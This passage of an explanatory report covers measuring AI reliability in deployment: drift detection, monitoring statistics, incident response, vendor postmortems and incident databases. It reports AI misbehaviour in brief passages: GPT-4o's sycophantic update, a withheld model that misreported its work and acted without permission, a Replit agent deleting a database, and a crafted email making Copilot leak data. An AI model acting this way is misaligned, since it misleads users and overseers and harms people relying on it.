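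Reliability is still the builders' main difficulty. When asked for their top priority, 38% of builders chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. In the interviews, teams said that they had too few test cases, that agents made more errors as tasks became more complex, and that older company software limited what the agents could do. Some found that a newer model broke an agent built around the old one, so they kept both models running.

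The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. They also focused on working systems, which leaves out companies that tried an agent and gave up. The survey therefore can't show whether limiting the number of steps an agent takes helps projects succeed, because the failed projects may have had the same limits. The study ended in November 2025, so companies may now allow newer models more steps.

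### Code changes that developers later undo

A record of AI's reliability at work requires counts of uses and failures, and a software company can keep both. Suppose a company orders its developers to double their output with the help of AI. Code changes per developer double, and the share the company later undoes does not rise.

Such a result would be encouraging because it would come from actual work. But if developers make twice as many changes and the same share is reverted, there are still about twice as many reverted changes, each of which someone has to notice and undo. The reverted share also leaves out faulty changes that developers repair with another change and faults that nobody notices. Busier reviewers could therefore let more errors through without raising it. And developers under orders to double their output may split their work into smaller pieces, which are easier to get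 right.

The developers would also remain part of the system, so the result wouldn't apply to a coding agent that works alone. To find faults in changes that nobody reverted, the company could have engineers closely review a random sample of changes from before and after the order, without telling them which were which.

### Why abandoned projects don't give a failure rate

In 2025 many news stories repeated the claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally and colleagues, which *Measuring Agents in Production* describes as a study of economic viability from executives' point of view. Such studies count a pilot as a failure if the company doesn't see enough benefit from it. The figure is therefore the share of projects that disappointed companies, rather than the share of tasks on which the AI produced wrong outputs.

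The failure rate of AI projects doesn't measure how often the AI systems themselves fail. Suppose 20 shops try a refund chatbot and 19 drop it, a project failure rate of 95%. One shop found that the chatbot saved less than it cost, another couldn't connect it to an old payment system, and in a third the manager who wanted it left. All 19 chatbots might have failed in only 0.1% of conversations. The twentieth shop, which never checked a sample of conversations, might have kept a chatbot that fails in 5% of them.

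Some projects end because their agents are unreliable, but the total doesn't show how many. Many companies would also struggle to say whether a project had succeeded. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the people or software that did the job before, and 26% said there was no meaningful comparison to make.

Pan and colleagues use incident stories to learn about causes but decline to calculate rates from them, and abandoned projects should be used the same way. A company that ends a pilot usually still has its logs. If it published how many tasks the agent attempted, how many it got wrong and why the company stopped, other deployers could tell whether the system was unreliable or unprofitable.

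## Detecting decline over time

A refund chatbot that failed in 0.4% of conversations last spring could be failing twice as often by autumn, even if nobody at the shop has changed it.

### Why a working system gets worse

Dolin and colleagues divide drift into three types. In covariate shift, the system receives different inputs, but the right answer to each input stays the same. This would happen at the shop if a promotion brought in many customers who write in slang. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as it does in a clinic when flu season raises the share of patients who have flu. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as it would if the shop shortened its return period.

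Some causes lie in the system or its users. The supplier may change the model without telling the shop, which Bajaj lists as a separate failure type, and documents go out of date. People also adapt to the system. Once customers learn that the word "damaged" gets a quick refund, more of them will use it, and the word becomes weaker evidence that anything is broken.

### Drifting data and ageing models

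An alarm that monitors only a system's inputs can go off needlessly or miss a real decline. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found examples of both situations in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. One of their hospital models kept about the same accuracy for several years, although the patient data drifted downwards. On weather data, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, with no particular change in the data to explain it. A simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data.

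Vela and colleagues combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. For each pair, they simulated thousands of deployments, training a model on one year of data ending on a random date and testing it at a random later date. They divided the error at the later date by the error at the time of training. The models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs.

The 91% is not an estimate of the share of AI systems that decay, though people sometimes quote it that way. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this objection for pathology tools, and it applies to chatbots too. Of the 32 data sets, 15 are about delays at US airports and 11 about share prices, so they are far from a random sample of AI's uses. Vela and colleagues also kept only pairs of model and data set that predicted well at the start, which left more room to get worse. But they excluded data with abrupt changes,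 so real deployments may face harsher conditions.

*AI Gone Astray* (2022), another early study, ran its own copies of commercial sepsis models on a decade of hospital records. In the copy that declined most, the chance of scoring a patient with sepsis above one without it fell from 73% to 53%, barely better than guessing. That copy was based on Epic's approach, but the study did not test Epic's product itself.

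### Deployed medical models

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in daily use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table compares tests before release with results from the seventh month onwards. AUROC is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly, and below 1 when high risks are too high and low risks too low.

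| System | AUROC before | AUROC later | Slope before | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

With a calibration slope of 0.71 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 83%, and a predicted 2% to about 6%. In the first six months, the AUROC of the ward and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01 while their slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem months late.

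Missing and late data were much more strongly associated with poor calibration than changes in patients' age or sex were. Kopanitsa doesn't claim that late data caused the decline. The study covered four anonymous systems at one organisation, so it can't show how common such declines are.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between ranking and calibration. The researchers trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Patients' reasons for coming changed a great deal over that time. The average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in training, but the model's forecast of the beds needed each day was off by an average of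 7.4 beds. AUROC doesn't measure this kind of error, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. For example, if every estimated risk were a fifth too high, the AUROC would be the same, but the hospital would prepare a fifth too many beds.

Retraining every six months cut the bed error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. The error still grew over the years. It was only 0.04 beds in the training period, but that baseline is artificially low because the model learned from those same visits.

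Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic mostly caught simple problems. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly counts for two of them dropped to zero. One stopped receiving images because staff had renamed a type of scan. The other was cut off by a change to the hospital's computer systems, and the clinic retired it because an alternative was already in place. Counting weekly uses takes almost no effort, and an organization should do it before buying anything more elaborate.

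### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on identical questions, so changed inputs couldn't explain any difference. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say either model was getting worse in general, although many readers took the study as proof that ChatGPT was.

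*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. The reply tested 500 composite numbers and concluded that both versions were guessing, with the March version nearly always guessing "prime" and the June version "composite". It also objected that Chen and colleagues had marked code as a failure if the model put ordinary text around it, without checking whether the code was right.

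The 84.0% and 51.1% in the revised paper come from a balanced set of 500 primes and 500 composites. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on this set, so the March version was doing more than guessing. However, the critics used different composites. They left out numbers with a factor below 30, while most of Chen and colleagues' composites would have been divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version probably recognized easy composites and guessed on hard ones.

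Most of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the June version usually gave just the answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%. The critics concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed and that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability. They may be right, but a business whose prompt relied on the old behaviour would have had more failures either way.

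### Language models behind a changing interface

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, but a supplier can also change a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests, every hour for more than four months. It recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its next word, which can shift even when the text stays the same. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Nearly all of these involved models whose weights anyone can download, so customers might have expected them to stay fixed.

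The other 160 endpoints showed no change, and a suspected change doesn't necessarily make answers worse. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) provides direct evidence of a stable model. It tested a dated version of GPT-5.4 on the same 164 programming tasks in spring and again in August 2026. The model scored 0.84 both times on one measure, and there was no strong evidence of change on the other.

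An AI system's performance can change abruptly. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on the same predictions about materials. One model's typical error shifted sharply within a day in November 2024, when OpenAI changed the endpoint. Different systems can also change in opposite directions. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* repeated 88 questions about male infertility after a year and found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek had improved, while Perplexity's ratings had slipped.

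Test results may also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in its results. The study covered only one model and one task, but running repeated tests at the same hour, or spreading them over the week, takes no extra work.

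*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that human raters' standards rise over time, so an unchanged model appears to decline. The shop can check for this by mixing conversations that staff marked last spring into this week's sample. If staff now fail conversations that they passed then, at least part of the apparent decline comes from stricter marking.

### Comparing inputs and repeating questions

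To measure drift in inputs, a deployer can sort them into categories and compare the shares in two periods. Williams and colleagues used the population stability index:

index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 80% of the shop's refund requests used to be about clothing and 20% about electronics, and the shares are now 60% and 40%. The index is (−0.2) × ln(0.75) + 0.2 × ln(2), or about 0.20. Williams and colleagues count 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and anything higher as large. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and the index doesn't measure how well the chatbot handles electronics requests.

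Inputs are still worth monitoring because they are available immediately. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, that uses 48 inputs to predict which patients will be hospitalized within a year. In March 2023, a change of laboratory test kit caused one input to drift, and the drift grew over the next 18 months. Clalit's input monitoring detected the drift. Checking the predictions against outcomes would have been much slower, because outcomes take up to a year to arrive.

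Repeating the same test questions holds the inputs fixed, so a fall in the score suggests a problem with the system or the answer key. Cheap versions of this test detect any change in the model, not only a decline. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes prompts for which two possible next words are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can then alter which one it picks. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints. A deployer could run such a test every hour and run its graded questions whenever the test detects a change.

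If a shop's staff find more failures in its chatbot's live conversations, they can rerun last spring's conversations on today's chatbot and grade the answers against last spring's policy. If the chatbot still handles them well, the likely cause is new kinds of requests or a new policy. If it now fails on them, something in the system has changed.

### A cumulative-sum chart

Daily failure counts are noisy, and a real rise can be too small to stand out on any one day. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small excesses. Suppose staff review 200 conversations a day and the failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, so the expected count goes from 4 to 8. Each day the shop updates a running total, which can't go below zero:

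new total = old total + today's failures − 5.8

The 5.8 is the reference value. It has to lie between the two expected counts, and the best choice for counts like these is (8 − 4) / ln(8/4), or about 5.8. At a failure rate of 2%, the total tends to fall by 1.8 a day, so it stays near zero. At a rate of 4%, it rises by an average of 2.2 a day. An alarm set at 10 then takes 10 / 2.2, or about five days, to go off.

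| Day after the rise | Failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 11.0 (alarm) |

The chart takes longer to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. If the rate rises only to 3%, the total grows by 0.2 a day on average, and the alarm takes roughly three weeks. Detection is also slow when failures are rare. A rise from 0.4% to 0.8% takes about three weeks to detect, with the reference value reset to match. Checking 200 conversations a day at six minutes each takes 20 hours of work, which few shops could afford for a refund chatbot.

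### False alarms

An alternative is to run a separate test each day at the usual 5% level. With 200 conversations a day and a 2% failure rate, staff would raise the alarm whenever they found 8 or more failures. If the rate doubles, each day has a 55% chance of reaching 8, so this test detects the problem in about two days, faster than the chart. But it also raises a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary days, or 18 times a year, and staff will probably start ignoring it after a few months.

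The shop could reduce false alarms from the daily test by raising the threshold to 12 failures in a day. False alarms would then occur about once in three and a half years, but detecting a real doubling of the failure rate would take about nine days. The CUSUM chart does better because it combines evidence from several days. Its false alarms are at least 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, days apart on average. Raising its alarm level by 1 doubles that minimum and adds about half a day to detection. The right level depends on how much a day of undetected failures costs compared with a wasted investigation.

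Clustered failures would cause more false alarms than these figures suggest, so the shop should first try the chart on past records.

False alarms also increase with the number of monitors. If Clalit tested each of its 48 inputs every day at the 5% level, it could expect 2.4 false alarms a day. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false across many monitors and remain valid however often someone checks the results.

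A simple test of this sort starts with a score of 1. Each failed conversation multiplies the score by 2 (4% divided by 2%), and each good one multiplies it by 0.98 (96% divided by 98%). If the true rate is still 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if staff check it daily for years. However, the test is slow to detect changes that happen late. After 30 days at 2%, the score has fallen so far that it needs about 26 days at 4% to reach 20. The CUSUM chart avoids this problem because its total can't go below zero. It will raise a false alarm eventually, but it is the better choice for a chatbot that runs for years.

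### Late and missing ground truth

All of these tests need cases marked with the true outcome, which can arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, the hospital learned within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but a confirmed outpatient diagnosis took two to eight weeks. This delay adds to the time the chart takes to detect a decline. If the shop learns that a refund was wrong only when the parcel arrives two weeks later, a decline that would have taken five days to detect takes nineteen.

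Cases whose outcomes are known early can also mislead. An angry customer complains the same evening, but a wrong refund that pleased the customer may not be discovered until the item reaches the warehouse, if at all. The shop should therefore compare each month's conversations after the same waiting time, such as two weeks.

One response is to use a substitute outcome that arrives sooner. Dolin and colleagues give the example of hospital readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that such substitutes add errors and may become less reliable over time, so someone still has to check them against the real outcome. Kopanitsa suggests using missing and late data as an early warning, then confirming it with outcomes. This suits a hospital system with dozens of inputs. A chatbot has fewer such signals, although a rise in failed order lookups would be a good one.

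Ground truth can also disappear because of how a hospital uses the system. If AI reports normal chest X-rays on its own, no radiologist reads them, so there is no second opinion to compare. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. The hospital gives up a little of the time it saved but can still measure how many abnormal X-rays the system misses.

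### When a prediction changes its own outcome

A sepsis alarm is meant to prompt treatment, and successful treatment can make the alarm look less accurate than it is. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent serious illness in 20 of those 40. The records then show 20 seriously ill patients out of 100. An analyst who expected 40 would wrongly conclude that the alarm's precision had halved.

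Treatment could explain part of Kopanitsa's result. The calibration slope fell most for the ward and sepsis systems, which use a list of patients or a live alert to prompt staff to act. If staff successfully treat the patients with the highest scores, those patients do better than predicted, and the slope falls. Kopanitsa acknowledges this possible bias, and the study can't separate it from real decline. The bias can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The ward system predicts transfers to intensive care, and a doctor may transfer a patient because of a high score.

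Retraining on such records could produce a worse model, because it may learn that patients who look very ill usually recover, without learning that treatment was the reason. Hospitals should at least record what staff did after each prediction. The cleanest remedy is to hide the prediction in a small random share of cases and compare the outcomes. The shop can easily have an employee decide 1% of refund requests without seeing the chatbot's answer, but withholding a sepsis alarm that doctors believe in is much harder to justify.

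### The argument for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates. They would test separately for changes in patient data and drops in performance, which hospitals often confuse. The first test compares patients' data from before and after release. The second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, such as three percentage points. If it has, the hospital looks for the groups of patients most affected.

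They also considered models that keep learning from new data, which could adapt without waiting for an alarm. They rejected these as the main safeguard because continual learning needs frequent ground truth, can adapt to random noise, and leaves no fixed version for a regulator to examine. Williams and colleagues' six-monthly retraining avoids the last problem because each version stays fixed until the next.

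Detecting a decline mainly requires enough cases in which the AI's output has been checked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital needs about 540 checked cases from each period. To show that the same fall exceeds a tolerance of three points, it needs about 3,400 from each period. There may never be that many cases of a rare condition or from a small group of patients. A hospital that repeats the test every month needs a larger sample or a sequential method.

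The proposed test also assumes that performance is acceptable unless the data show otherwise, so a hospital that checks only 50 cases will almost always pass. Dolin and colleagues recommend the test for demonstrating sustained performance, but a pass with 50 cases demonstrates very little. For a sepsis alarm, it would be safer to require the hospital to show that any fall in performance is smaller than three points. A small sample would then make the system more likely to fail, which would give the hospital a reason to check more cases.

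Their framework covers models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, and they leave chatbots and other generative systems to future work. The shop can still adopt the practice of fixing a tolerance in advance, since its staff can mark each sampled refund conversation as a pass or a failure.

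## Responding to a failure and reporting it

After an alarm or a customer complaint, the shop has to confirm the failure, limit the harm, and roll back or restrict the chatbot. It then has to find the cause, fix it, retest, and check in live use that the failure rate fell. Limiting the harm comes before finding the cause because customers keep writing to the chatbot while engineers investigate.

### From the first alarm to the repair

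To confirm a failure, staff compare the conversation with the order record and then try to make the chatbot fail again. One attempt that doesn't fail is weak evidence against a fault, because a fault that shows up in 10% of attempts takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The shop shouldn't wait that long for the most severe failures. A credible report that the chatbot opened a stranger's account is reason enough to switch off account access before confirming the failure.

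Restricting the system is often the quickest way to limit harm. The shop can turn off the refund tool, lower the $500 limit or send all refund requests to employees. It also has to find the customers affected by the fault, which is easy if the log records which version of the system handled each conversation. The law may set a deadline for reporting the failure to a regulator.

A rollback takes minutes if a new prompt caused the fault and the shop kept the old prompt with its documents and tool settings. It won't recover money the chatbot has already paid out. It also won't help if the fault came from a change in the world, because the earlier version has no newer information about sofas.

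Switching to a different model is a poor emergency measure. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a running system in the past year, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost none. Most of these swaps were presumably planned upgrades, so an emergency swap could go worse.

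To find the cause, engineers can rerun the failed conversations while restoring one component at a time to its earlier version, first the prompt and then the documents. They should also try combinations, because two changes that are harmless alone can cause a failure together. After the repair, they retest the failed conversations and a set that used to go well, since a repair can cause new failures. For example, a chatbot changed to demand proof of identity twice may no longer let people into other people's accounts, but it may also turn away real customers.

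Checking the repair in live use requires a large sample. If the fault had raised the failure rate from 2% to 4%, staff would need to read about 1,140 conversations from before the repair and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the return to 2%. A smaller sample is easy to misread, because shops tend to make repairs after a bad week, and the next week is usually better anyway. In the ten weekly samples used earlier to show clustering, 8 failures in one week were followed by 3 in the next, and a manager who had edited the prompt in between would have credited the edit for the drop.

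### Time to detect and time to recover

Time to detect runs from the start of a fault until someone recognises it. Time to recover runs from then until the failure rate is back to normal for every customer, which can be well after engineers release a fix. Together they determine how much damage a fault does:

extra failures = conversations per day × rise in failure rate × (days to detect + days to recover)

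The shop has about 650 refund conversations a day, so a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% means 13 extra failures a day. If the shop takes five days to detect the rise and one to recover, that is 78 extra failures. If it must wait two more weeks for parcels to arrive before it can tell which refunds were wrong, the total is 260. Cutting the recovery from a day to an hour would prevent only about 12 of them, so this shop should spend its money on faster detection.

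A repair also creates a new version of the system, which needs its own evidence of reliability. Engineers in other industries track failures and repairs with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), a standing record that links each failure to its cause, its repair and the evidence that the repair worked. Pan and colleagues apply FRACAS to AI and count a retrained model, a revised policy or a tighter permission as a repair. When a system learns from its own experience, they treat each change it makes to itself and keeps as a new version that someone has to test again.

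### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting it to produce answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

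The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the model's answers were too focused on pleasing them.

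OpenAI staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The fault had lasted about five days. That was a quick response, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

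OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, could now block a release even if users liked the model. It seems to have acted on this at least once. In September 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Pearl's (2026) *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*.

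OpenAI's 2025 account gives no rate of sycophantic answers before, during or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the new version was than the old one, which the company restored.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the computers and software that run its Claude models. In early August, users began to complain that answers had become worse. At first the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent.

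The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

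The percentage of users affected is much higher than the percentage of messages because each user sends many messages. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 messages has a 33% chance that at least one is misrouted, if the errors are independent. They weren't independent here, since follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users were therefore affected much more than others, and their complaints seemed to contradict one another. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic mentioned "a small percentage" of requests. That was a fair description of most of August, but not of the worst hour.

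The second fault was a wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, that sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. An answer in English might then contain a few Thai characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault appeared after a repair. In December 2024, engineers found that the software on some chips occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes gave completely wrong results. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could come or go depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

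Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and tried them on small groups first. But the tests were too noisy to pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's routine change. A log of changes next to the chart of complaints might have shortened the search, though a company of that size makes many changes a day.

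Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. It reported how many requests reached the wrong servers, but not how many of those got a bad answer, so the rise in the failure rate is unknown.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time, the causes were three changes to the software around the model.

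| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning deleted too often | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic deliberately reduced the model's reasoning in the first change because long reasoning had made the program look frozen. In the company's tests, less reasoning lowered quality only slightly. Users disagreed that the trade-off was worth it, and Anthropic reversed the change.

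The second was a programming error. The software was meant to clear an agent's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, so the agent worked with less and less record of why it had started. The error got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it.

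The third change was a line in the prompt that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing found no harm. Anthropic later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality.

In 2025 Anthropic promised better tests, but users still noticed the 2026 faults first. The promise mostly concerned the servers, and these faults were elsewhere in the deployed system. The company now says it will have more of its staff use the same version as the public, run a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

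Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that the explanation came too late, seven weeks after the first change, and that developers need to hear about a fault while it is happening. This is reasonable even when the cause is unknown, because a notice saying "some users report worse code, and we are investigating" would have given customers a reason to check their code more carefully.

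### Four public collections of incidents

A company's own account reaches its customers. Public collections of incidents are meant to let everyone else learn from a failure too.

The AI Incident Database, the oldest of the four described here, opened in 2020 and indexes harms and near harms, mostly from news reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to add. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by one of those editors, lists 148 new incidents for May to July 2026, compared with 101 for August to October 2025 in Atherton's November 2025 roundup. By late September, the numbering on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697.

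The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is much larger, with about 18,100 entries in early October 2026. Software collects news articles, groups those about the same event, and labels each event an incident or a hazard. The total includes hazards, events in which harm was plausible but hadn't happened. One event labelled a hazard, for example, came from an article about the possible use of AI for espionage.

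The MIT tracker takes its incident reports from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to sort them by cause, type of harm and other features. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers to test whether the automatic sorting can be trusted.

The newest collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only AI agents and a few other autonomous systems. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, up to 5 September 2026. Each record must have a working link and a supporting quotation. The registry separates real harm, which occurred in 184 cases (38%), from demonstrations that harm was possible. The real harms include the Replit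 agent's deletion of a database. A crafted email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data counts as a demonstration because nobody documented a victim. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents.

### What a rising count means

As with the court filings that cite invented cases, a rising count of incidents can reflect more use of AI, more reporting or more failures. None of the collections records how much AI is used, so nobody can separate these causes afterwards. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that tracks AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving users, recorded 306 cases in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). A count can double in a month because systems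 fail more often, for example after a bad release, or because more people post about failures.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton warns that the latest batch contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because he searched the local press for them, and that it includes older events, such as a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023. Totals for past years keep changing because older events are added later, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

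The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. This measure adjusts for press attention but not for how much AI is used. It would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

Many recorded incidents aren't failures in the sense used here. The MIT AI Risk Repository classed 51% of incidents as intentional in one analysis. In Atherton's latest batch, 64 of the 148 concern scams, political manipulation or sexual images, and in most of these the AI did what its user wanted. An entry can also cover anywhere from one victim to thousands. In one, Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users.

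Shares within a database can mislead in the same way. In Kumar and colleagues' main sample, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. This gap isn't strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the assistant records came from security researchers who report weaknesses before anyone exploits them. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 45% and 42%. Some of the groups are very small, so the similar shares don't show that autonomy is safe.

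The public collections also miss most of what companies see. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. If companies published even a tenth of these, the public counts would rise sharply even if the number of failures stayed the same.

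### What the databases are good for

A database can show that a kind of failure has happened, which is enough reason to test for it. The shop's engineers could search it for reports about support chatbots that control accounts and find one saying that Meta's AI support bot had let people take over well-known Instagram accounts. They could then try the same method on their own identity check.

Kumar and colleagues use their registry to find gaps in existing tests. In all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a well-known security benchmark for agents, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to find. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as destructive commands that nobody asked for, and 87 of these failures did real harm. An agent could therefore pass every case in the benchmark and still delete a customer's files without being attacked. The registry is much less useful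 for choosing a remedy, because for 390 of its 487 records the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard worked.

### The comparison with aviation

The AI Incident Database is modelled partly on aviation, which handles accidents and near misses separately. In the United States, airlines must report accidents, and independent investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board establish the cause. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Their reports are often about their own mistakes. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly.

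A crash in December 1974 led to this reporting system. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Similarly, if fifty shops use the same faulty model, one could discover the fault without the others hearing about it.

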